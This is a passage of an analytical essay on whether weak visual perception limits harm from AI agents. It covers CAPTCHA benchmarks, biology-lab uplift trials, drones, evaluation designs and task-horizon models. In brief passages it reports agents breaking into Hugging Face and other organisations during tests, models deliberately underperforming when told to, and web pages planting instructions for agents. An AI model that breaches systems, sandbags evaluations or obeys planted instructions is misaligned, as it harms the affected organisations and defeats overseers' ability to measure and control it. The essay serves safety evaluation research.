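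Developers improve vision for ordinary commercial reasons. Training a model to read crowded spreadsheets and small print on invoices may also help it read a dial, a dish of cells or a distorted word, even if nobody at the company intended that. Perception could also improve without any change to the model, if a harness sends sharper or more frequent screenshots or a customer adds a separate vision system. Adding one doesn't always help, though. GPT-4o did worse when researchers paired it with a system specialized in locating controls.

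*Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. *Safety Cases* recommends that auditors keep checking whether the argument still holds and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. Neither practice helps much if the safety case doesn't mention that it depends on the system's poor vision, because nobody will know that a vision update calls for a new test.

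Even before any update, weak perception protects people only if the harmful act requires seeing, the system can't get the missing information another way, and it fails harmlessly when it misreads a scene.

### Puzzles that tell people from programs

Websites use CAPTCHAs, short puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to prevent fake accounts, mass copying of content and fraud. The earliest ones relied entirely on weak perception, since they worked only as long as programs could not read distorted letters. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* how designers switched to puzzles that involved recognising objects in photographs once software could read the letters, and later to small logic puzzles, until programs could solve those too.

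Leading models now solve many of the logic puzzles that recently stopped them. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 kinds of modern puzzle, leaving out distorted text and simple image recognition because basic programs could already solve those. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every agent scored far lower. By early 2026, Liu and colleagues found that leading models solved one existing kind of puzzle every time and a harder kind 80% to 90% of the time. In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90.0%, and the weakest averaged 9.4%. The studies used different puzzles, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

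Much of the remaining protection comes from checks on the agent's behavior and from puzzles with several steps, rather than from weak perception. On eight kinds of puzzle, Song and colleagues also checked whether the agent's actions were consistent with solving the puzzle. This check doesn't make the images harder to read, yet it cut Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 88.0% to 23.8%. The best model under this check, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45.0%. Song and colleagues also found that weaker models misread the puzzles, while stronger ones failed mainly when they had to keep track of several steps. Perception still matters when the puzzles are harder to see. On the five kinds that have a harder version, with tighter tolerances and more confusing images, Opus's success rate fell from about 98% to 62%.

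Designers can also replace puzzles that no longer work. Liu and colleagues invented 27 new kinds. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. The gap is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept a kind only if another strong model solved fewer than 30% of the trial examples and people solved more than 90%. Judging from its scores, GPT-5.2 also seems to have attempted only five puzzles of each kind, so 5.9% would be eight successes. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the result doesn't show whether the puzzles would stop a current model.

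A CAPTCHA may offer little security even if models rarely solve it, because one success can be enough to let a program in. Websites can limit the number of attempts, and the cost and delay of running a model also help. People took an average of 31 seconds per puzzle, while models set to reason at length could need 16 to 77 minutes for a complex one. Faster and cheaper models would weaken that protection even if their perception did not improve. Making the puzzles harder could exclude more people with disabilities, some of whom CAPTCHAs already shut out.

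### Laboratory work

Dangerous biology requires practical skill as well as knowledge. A beginner may need an experienced colleague to tell healthy cells from dying ones or to notice that a sample is contaminated. A model that cannot interpret a photograph of the sample is a poor substitute for that colleague, so weak vision might limit how much it can help someone with harmful aims.

Models now do well on written tests of this skill. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virus research, and 172 of its 279 questions require images (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a similar test with 350 unpublished questions, on which every model beat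 the average human score of 40%.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of how long weak vision held models back. The institute writes questions like those a beginner might ask about a photograph of bacterial colonies, a contaminated sample or an instrument reading. Models first beat experts on these questions in mid-2025, about a year after they first did so on troubleshooting questions in general. The two sets of questions differ in more than the images, but if weak vision provided a safety margin here, it lasted about a year.

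A high score on an image-based test doesn't show that the model read the images well, since it may have worked out the answers from the accompanying text and its knowledge of what usually goes wrong. The model card also contains weak evidence that vision was not the main weakness. The models that beat people on the virology questions did worse than experts at finding errors in written laboratory protocols, where the median expert scored 42%. The two tests used different people and questions, but one would expect the opposite result if reading images were the harder part for the models.

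Written tests also leave out the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading models with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

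So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers estimated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. The trial provides little evidence about newer models.

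We can learn even less about perception from the results. About 60% of the people with models uploaded images, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But participants chose when to upload images, and those who were struggling may have uploaded more. Growing cells requires judging their health by eye, yet access to a model seemed to help most with this task, with 68.8% of people succeeding with a model and 55.3% without one. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave incorrect sequences and reagents, which are errors of knowledge or reasoning.

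Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn techniques such as sterile handling better from a demonstration than from text. If so, part of the problem was the models' limited ability to demonstrate techniques, rather than their perception.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its own studies, beginners who used a model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship, but their estimate is too imprecise to contradict that finding. Neither comparison shows that using a model more caused success, because more motivated people may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

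A human assistant can also make up for a model's poor vision. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* mentions early examples in which AI directs the experiments and people carry out the physical work. Someone who knows what to look for can describe a sample in words, so weak vision protects mainly against beginners who don't know what to describe and robots that work unattended. Physical control may limit the robots more than vision does, as it did in the simulated laboratory described earlier.

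### Robots and drones

A remote supervisor can correct a robot when it misreads something. Without one, the robot has to rely on its own perception, so weak perception limits what it can do unattended, including any harm it could cause.

The public robot tests covered so far provide only indirect evidence about this margin, because they measure deliveries, household chores and driving. The results for the simulated humanoid and the butter-delivery robot suggest that clumsy hands or poor navigation would stop many harmful uses of a household robot even if it could see perfectly.

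Clumsiness provides less of a safety margin with drones. Like a car, a drone mainly has to detect things, track them and steer, so weak perception may account for more of what it cannot do. Driverless taxis already recognise and track people and vehicles without a remote driver, at least within mapped areas and with expensive sensors. That doesn't show that a small, cheap drone could do the same in smoke, at night or against people who are trying to hide. None of the robot tests described here measures whether a drone can find and identify a particular person or vehicle.

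Weak perception is also unreliable protection against armed drones. A program that misreads a CAPTCHA usually fails to get in, but an armed drone that misidentifies its target may attack someone else. Poor vision protects people only if the drone doesn't attack when the identification is uncertain, or if its operator decides not to launch it. An attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt has little reason to wait for better vision.

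### Harm through code and networks

Weak vision offered no protection in some of the most serious incidents so far, because the agents worked through code and networks. OpenAI has reported that agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

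Other cyber abilities have also improved without depending much on images. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on tasks such as finding vulnerabilities in code. Between early 2024 and late 2025, average success on the tasks it rates as apprentice-level rose from just over 10% to 50%. Better vision would add little to an attack carried out by reading and writing text. It would matter more where a system appears only as an image on a screen, though agents can sometimes bypass the visible interface there too.

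### Accidents that better perception would prevent

Poor vision can also cause accidental harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a mistake in a chat often remains text, while an agent with access to real software can turn the same mistake into a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended payment. How serious the result is may depend on a small icon or checkbox. An agent working from an old screenshot may also click "Confirm" on a dialog it has never seen.

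When Song and colleagues surrounded their puzzles with irrelevant or deceptive content, four of the five leading models lost between 8 and 11 points. GPT-5.4's average did not fall, but its scores rose by more than 30 points on some kinds of puzzle and fell by more than 30 on others, so chance or the page layout may have affected the results. A misled agent in this test only failed a puzzle, but on a real website the same mistake could lead it to press a fake download button.

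Better perception might also have prevented some of the mistakes described earlier, such as the video edit that covered the wrong side of the picture and the purchase approval that an agent missed in a chat. There is little evidence of how many it would prevent. In the simulations of the Uber crash, another braking system usually avoided the pedestrian, but the simulations changed the braking rules as well as the perception, so they do not isolate the effect of better perception. In EgoUseBench, an accurate description of a changing scene prevented a few wrong choices, but most failures remained.

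Better vision could make some accidents more likely. An attacker may plant instructions for agents in a web page, and a model that reads small or faint text well might follow an instruction that a weaker model would have missed. It is unclear whether this happens often enough to matter. The remedy would be to teach the model which text to trust, since making it read less accurately would also make it miss genuine warnings.

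Better perception is therefore likely to prevent more harm than it causes when an office agent or a delivery robot has a legitimate task. The balance is different when the user wants to do harm, because the errors that better perception removes may have been protecting other people.

### An early-warning test for perception

Developers already publish some measurements of perception, but don't necessarily connect them to a safety margin. The gpt-oss model card lists its image-based virology test next to a test of written protocols. If a later model scored higher on the image-based test, the result alone would not show whether it had learned more biology or become better at reading photographs. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model makes far fewer errors in locating controls on a screen. This is a fairly direct measure of perception, but the test uses ordinary office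 and design software and involves nothing dangerous.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out the 62% that include images, and warns that its results don't apply to the full test. If a later version of the model could read images, its developer could not tell from the old score how much the risk had changed.

To track perception as a separate safety-relevant capability, a developer could adapt oracle substitution. The developer would give the model the same harmless proxy task twice, once with the original images and once with an accurate written description of what they show. The difference between the two scores would estimate the safety margin. The invented numbers below show how a developer might interpret the results.

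| Success with images | Success with a description | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | Something other than perception prevents most of the harm |
| 10% | 70% | Weak perception provides most of the protection |
| 65% | 70% | Perception provides almost no protection any more |

The middle row is the most worrying because the model already has the other skills it needs, so an ordinary vision update could raise its success from 10% to as much as 70%. The description would have to leave out any interpretation that the model should supply itself. For example, it could describe the cells' shape and colour but not say that they are dying, which would give away the diagnosis. A third run with neither images nor a description would show how much the model can guess from the question.

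The first row would be reassuring about vision updates only if it reflected the model's full ability. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models can deliberately underperform when told to, though it has not caught one doing so unprompted during its tests. The harness can also hide an ability. When Liu and colleagues ran the same model in three harnesses, it solved between 0% and 4.4% of their new puzzles. In the institute's cyber tests, an improved harness raised one model's success by nearly 10 points. A developer would therefore have to use the best harness available and, as the inability argument requires, train the model on the proxy tasks before concluding that it cannot do them.

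The test would also need live scenes, because still photographs don't show whether a system can follow a moving object or notice a new message. For systems that can cause physical harm, the test should count wrong actions separately from refusals and requests for help. If two drones each identify the right target 10% of the time, one that does nothing the rest of the time is much less dangerous than one that attacks the wrong target.

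## Whether better perception would extend autonomy abruptly

In the invented example above, better vision raises a model's success from 10% to 70% because the model already has every other skill the task requires. The same might be true of agents in general. If their reasoning has advanced further than their perception, they have a great deal of ability that they can't use, and fixing perception would make much of it usable at once.

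The most specific evidence for this view is a remark by Thomas Kwa, a main contributor to the research on time horizons. In a January note on METR's website (2026), he says that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but "40-100x lower for visual computer use tasks, due to eg poor perception". An agent that can handle an hour of programming would manage about a minute of such work on a screen. Kwa adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

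The comparison dates from 2025. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gives figures from May of that year that help to explain it. The best agent scored 42.5% on OSWorld, where the median task takes a person 112 seconds, so its time horizon on computer-use tasks was probably below two minutes. The best model's time horizon on software tasks was about an hour.

The comparison covers whole tasks, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from perception. Kwa first guessed in 2025 that models were bad at acting coherently, while another reader thought poor vision and mouse control were a more likely explanation.

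Agents have since become much better at computer use, and scores on OSWorld reached 86% by August 2026. On OSWorld 2.0, the models with published breakdowns completed at most 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. The time horizon for computer use in mid-2026 was therefore between about 2 and 45 minutes. Horizons on software tasks have grown too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, is 4 hours 49 minutes, which would make the gap between 6-fold and 145-fold. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the gap has narrowed, and the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent using a screen.

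### A model of chained steps

Suppose that a task has n steps. At each step, the agent perceives correctly with probability p and gets everything else right with probability q. (In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the same letters stood for failure rates.) If any error ruins the task, the chance of success is (pq)^n. The agent has a 50% chance of success when

n = ln 0.5 / (ln p + ln q).

With perfect perception, ln p is 0, so the length becomes ln 0.5 / ln q. Perfect perception therefore multiplies the 50% task length by 1 + ln p / ln q, where p is its value before the improvement. The next table assumes that the agent perceives correctly at 97% of steps.

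| Reliability of everything else (q) | 50% length now | 50% length with perfect perception | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 11 steps | 23 steps | 2 |
| 99% | 17 steps | 69 steps | 4 |
| 99.9% | 22 steps | 693 steps | 31 |

The three agents perform similarly today, because their poor perception ends most runs before anything else can go wrong. Perfect perception would make one of them 30 times as capable as another. An agent's current success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much it would gain from better perception.

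The factor depends only on perception's share of the fatal errors, s, and equals 1/(1 − s). Perception would have to cause 97.5% of fatal errors to explain a 40-fold gap by itself, and 99% to explain a 100-fold gap. With p at 97%, everything else would have to go wrong only once in roughly 1,300 to 3,250 steps.

Failure studies rarely find shares that high. In the data-analysis tests by Rahman and colleagues, grounding caused 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, which implies a factor of 1.5. The highest estimate in Xue and colleagues' study, 54%, implies a factor of only 2.2. Older agents come closer to Kwa's figure. Rahman and colleagues attribute 80% of failures by GPT-4o and 94.4% of failures by OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent to grounding, which implies factors of 5 and 18. Perception may well have explained a large part of the gap in 2025 and a much smaller part a year later.

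### Converting measured gains into task length

Oracle substitutions give a more direct estimate. If the risk per step is constant, the ratio of the logarithms of the success rates without and with the oracle shows how much longer tasks could become at the same success rate. METR fits a different curve, in which success falls more slowly on long tasks. Ho points out that on this curve a fourfold change in the odds of success goes with a fourfold change in task length, so the ratio of the odds gives a second estimate.

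| Change | Success before and after | Factor with constant risk | Factor on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on OSWorld, accessibility tree instead of screenshots | 62.8% to 66.1% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data analysis, no grounding errors (calculated upper limit) | 56.7% to 71% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 in PRISM, true object lists | 62% to 74% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| *PARTNR*, true map | 30% to 57% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
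| HomeRobot's learned agent, true object masks | 0.4% to 14.8% | 2.9 | 43 |

Apart from HomeRobot, every factor is about 3 or less. Some are too low because the tests include tasks that no agent can complete, which limits the success rate even with perfect perception. In both conditions of the OSWorld comparison, the agent could also avoid using much of the screen by writing code. However, correcting for the impossible tasks would not raise a factor of 1.2 to 40.

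HomeRobot's two estimates differ so much because a success rate of 0.4% is in the tail of the curve, where the choice of curve determines the estimate. The length of task the robot could handle might have increased 43-fold, yet it still failed 85% of its tasks. An agent that starts with almost no ability can improve by a large multiple without becoming autonomous.

### Whether the risk stays the same during a task

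In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposes the constant-risk model, in which an agent has the same risk of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task. Every agent therefore has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If that length is one hour, the agent has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord finds that the model fits METR's software results about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. He takes the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

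People do better on long tasks than they would if their risk of failure stayed constant over time. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. Constant risk would then imply 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. This may be because they are better at correcting their mistakes, but the same pattern would appear if some people in the group were much better than others.

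In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind about the agents and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the risk vary. In Hamilton's model, the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

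How much perfect perception would add depends on k. Suppose perfect perception cut the total risk on any task to a quarter. Total risk grows in proportion to t^k, so the 50% length would grow by a factor of 4^(1/k). That factor is 4 if the risk is constant (k = 1), about 10 if k is 0.6, and 2 if k is 2. If Hamilton is right, the simple model understates the jump.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths are not enough to tell whether an agent's risk of failure per minute changes during a task. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. Agents fail the harder ones early, so most of the long tasks they complete are easy ones. The average risk per minute therefore seems to fall with task length, even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

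Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. If tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent will solve some every time and others never, so two runs will both succeed almost as often as a single run does. In Zhao's model, the probability that two runs both succeed on a task of length t equals the probability that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long.

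Zhao applied this to METR's records and found no model for which the risk clearly falls. For the leading models, the median estimates of k are between about 2 and 2.5, which means the risk rises. At those values, a factor of 4 would shrink to about 2.

This estimate is fragile. It assumes, among other things, that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones. In METR's newer data, the evidence that k exceeds 1 disappears for the leading models when Zhao includes only tasks that people have been timed on. Even if risk stays constant during a run, k could be high because tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. These records also come mainly from software work, so k could differ for screen work.

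### Errors that affect later steps

The simple model also assumes that one mistake has no effect on the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that requires no vision or planning. The researchers gave a language model a dictionary of common words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

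Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy at each turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the model made, and this happened with larger models too.

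The same could happen to an agent that misreads a screen and writes a false account of it into its notes. Fixing its perception would then also prevent later errors of other kinds, so the gain would be larger than the simple model predicts. But this extra gain is probably small for the newest agents. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering made no more mistakes after a history full of errors than after a clean one, and leading agents now generally reason before they act.

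Reasoning also made models far more reliable. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the risk of error is the same at every step, GPT-5's result means about one error in 10,000 steps. If agents were that reliable at everything except perception, better vision would let them complete far longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues caution that real tasks have many possible actions and sources of error that their test leaves out. To file an expense claim, for example, an agent must decide which numbers to add, and the runs on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that agents make such decisions much less reliably.

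Mistakes are also often reversible. An agent that clicks the wrong button can usually close the window and try again. If an agent misperceives 3% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of these errors, only 0.3% of steps contain an unrepaired perception error. If other failures occur at 1% of steps, perfect perception would lengthen the tasks the agent can complete by a factor of 1.3, compared with 4 if it repaired none of its perception errors. Better checking can therefore achieve much of what better perception would, although an agent has to see the result of an action to check it.

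### Why gains could still come quickly

The chained-step model multiplies the success rate of perception by those of the other skills, so the same improvement in vision helps an agent more if it plans well. The next table gives the chance of completing a 100-step task.

| Steps perceived correctly | Everything else right at 99% of steps | Everything else right at 99.9% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 4% |
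| 99% | 13% | 33% |
| 99.5% | 22% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 33% | 82% |
| 100% | 37% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, the agent goes from failing almost every time to succeeding four times out of five as perception improves from 97% to 99.9%. That improvement requires eliminating 29 out of 30 perception errors, so it would take time even if the final scores alone seemed to jump. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the error rate on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by about two-thirds, and it would take three successive reductions of that size to eliminate that many errors. If each takes several months, the whole improvement would take three times as long. In the left-hand column, success never rises above 37%, however accurate the agent's perception.

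Reliability requirements can also make progress look sudden. METR says that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to detect. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the task length an agent can handle at 98% reliability is only about a thirty-fourth of the length at 50%. An agent that perceives 97% of steps correctly and gets everything else right at 99.9% can't reach 98% reliability on even a single step. With perfect perception, it could complete 20 steps at that reliability. An employer might reasonably go from giving the agent no work to giving it a good deal once its perception improved.

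Such a threshold could pass unnoticed, because current tests can't measure very high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors. The choice of curve matters even more here than it did for HomeRobot. According to Ord, Hamilton's model puts the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the length that METR's curve implies, and the data do not show which is right.

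Jobs would cross the threshold at different times, however, because they differ in length, in how much perception they require and in how much harm a mistake does. A form with five fields might become safe to delegate a year before a 300-step expense claim does. Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

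### What would hold agents back next

An agent with perfect vision would still forget constraints, stop too early and skip checks. Better vision would help least with work that agents can already do through text or code, because text access gives them some of the ability that better vision would.

Missing context is another obstacle. Ho considers several kinds of email he has received, including requests for feedback and messages about a possible job, and explains that AI usually didn't write them because it lacked information about what the two people had said in person or what the sender wanted. Some of that information never appears on a screen. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly says that an eight-hour horizon on its measure is closer to eight hours of work by a new hire or an outside contractor than by someone who knows the job well.

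Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that the main obstacle is training, because computer use lacks environments that a model can replay repeatedly. A programming exercise is easy to reset and grade automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practises a task and learns from its score. A live booking site is much harder to use this way. *OSWORLD 2.0* hosts imitation sites partly because real ones block automated visitors and keep histories that nobody can reproduce.

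If Patel is right, part of the 40–100-fold gap comes from a lack of practice, and a better image reader would not close that part. Replayable environments might close it by improving perception, planning and checking together, at a pace that would depend on how quickly developers could build them. Copying one booking site doesn't give a model practice with a hospital's record system, so progress might come one kind of software at a time. OSWorld scores have risen rapidly, which is compatible with his argument because the benchmark resets itself and grades automatically, like the environments he says are scarce.

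Adoption would also take time, as it did for driverless taxis, which spread from one mapped area to the next. Computer-use agents could spread faster, because a company can supply a new model to every customer on the same day without test drives or recovery crews. But customers would still have to give the agent access to their accounts, decide who is liable for its mistakes and reorganise work around it. Ho notes that past automation required a lot of reorganisation.

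METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different absolute levels. If computer use stays a constant factor behind software, agents will become more autonomous on screens at the same rate as in programming, with no sudden jump. At one doubling every seven months, the long-run rate in METR's original study, computer use would reach software's current level in about three years if the gap is 40-fold and about four if it is 100-fold.

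### Forecasts and outcomes

Scores on OSWorld rose somewhat more slowly than published forecasts had predicted. Ho predicted in May 2025 that the best score would go from 42.5% to above 85% by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 66.3% late in the year, and the leading models passed 85% only in the summer of 2026, so the rise took more than a year instead of eight months.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by the middle of that year. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, finds that the predictions for August came true in September. The review used scores from OSWorld-Verified rather than the original benchmark. The two versions are close enough for a rough comparison, but a difference between them could easily hide a delay of a month or two. The AI Futures Project's own assessment, *Grading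 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), covers many measures besides computer use and finds that progress on the quantitative ones was about 65% of the predicted pace.

The chained-step model can convert the OSWorld scores into task lengths. At about 30 steps per task, a score of 42.5% implies a fatal error at 2.8% of steps and a 50% length of 24 steps. A score of 86% implies an error at 0.5% of steps and a length of 138. Task length grew nearly sixfold in a little over a year, doubling about every six months. That is fast, but close to METR's long-run rate for software, and the growth was spread over several generations of models. Part of it may reflect the change of benchmark.

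Someone could forecast benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about autonomy. Epoch AI observes that two people can agree on how fast benchmarks will improve but disagree about when machines will match human workers, because one of them thinks the benchmarks are a poor guide.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental abilities, by scoring models on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. Visual processing is one of the ten, so perfect vision could raise a model's total by at most ten points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an article based on this definition, expects ordinary research and engineering to deal with most of the remaining gaps, including vision. It considers the ability to keep learning from experience more likely to require a breakthrough.

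Adding up ten scores treats each ability as useful on its own. But when a task is a chain of steps, an agent with excellent reasoning and poor vision may complete almost nothing, and the last few points of vision could matter more than all the others. The ten-point weight is therefore a poor estimate of how much better perception would add to an agent's work. The article's emphasis on memory does fit the failures on OSWorld 2.0, although forgetting a constraint during one task differs from failing to learn across many.

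### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, did rise abruptly in 2026. It consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals an agent has to discover by playing. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score in the spring was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness.

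Better vision probably had little to do with it. The games take place on coarse grids of coloured cells, at most 64 by 64, which a harness can give to a model as numbers. An agent doesn't have to read small print or click a button with an accuracy of a few pixels. It does have to recognise that a group of cells is a single object and that the object has moved, so better perception in a broader sense may have contributed.

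A second result for Astra points more clearly to memory. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The model's vision was the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from the software around it. At least part of that increase came from helping the model keep track of what it had already seen. An agent's abilities can therefore increase abruptly when one weak component improves.
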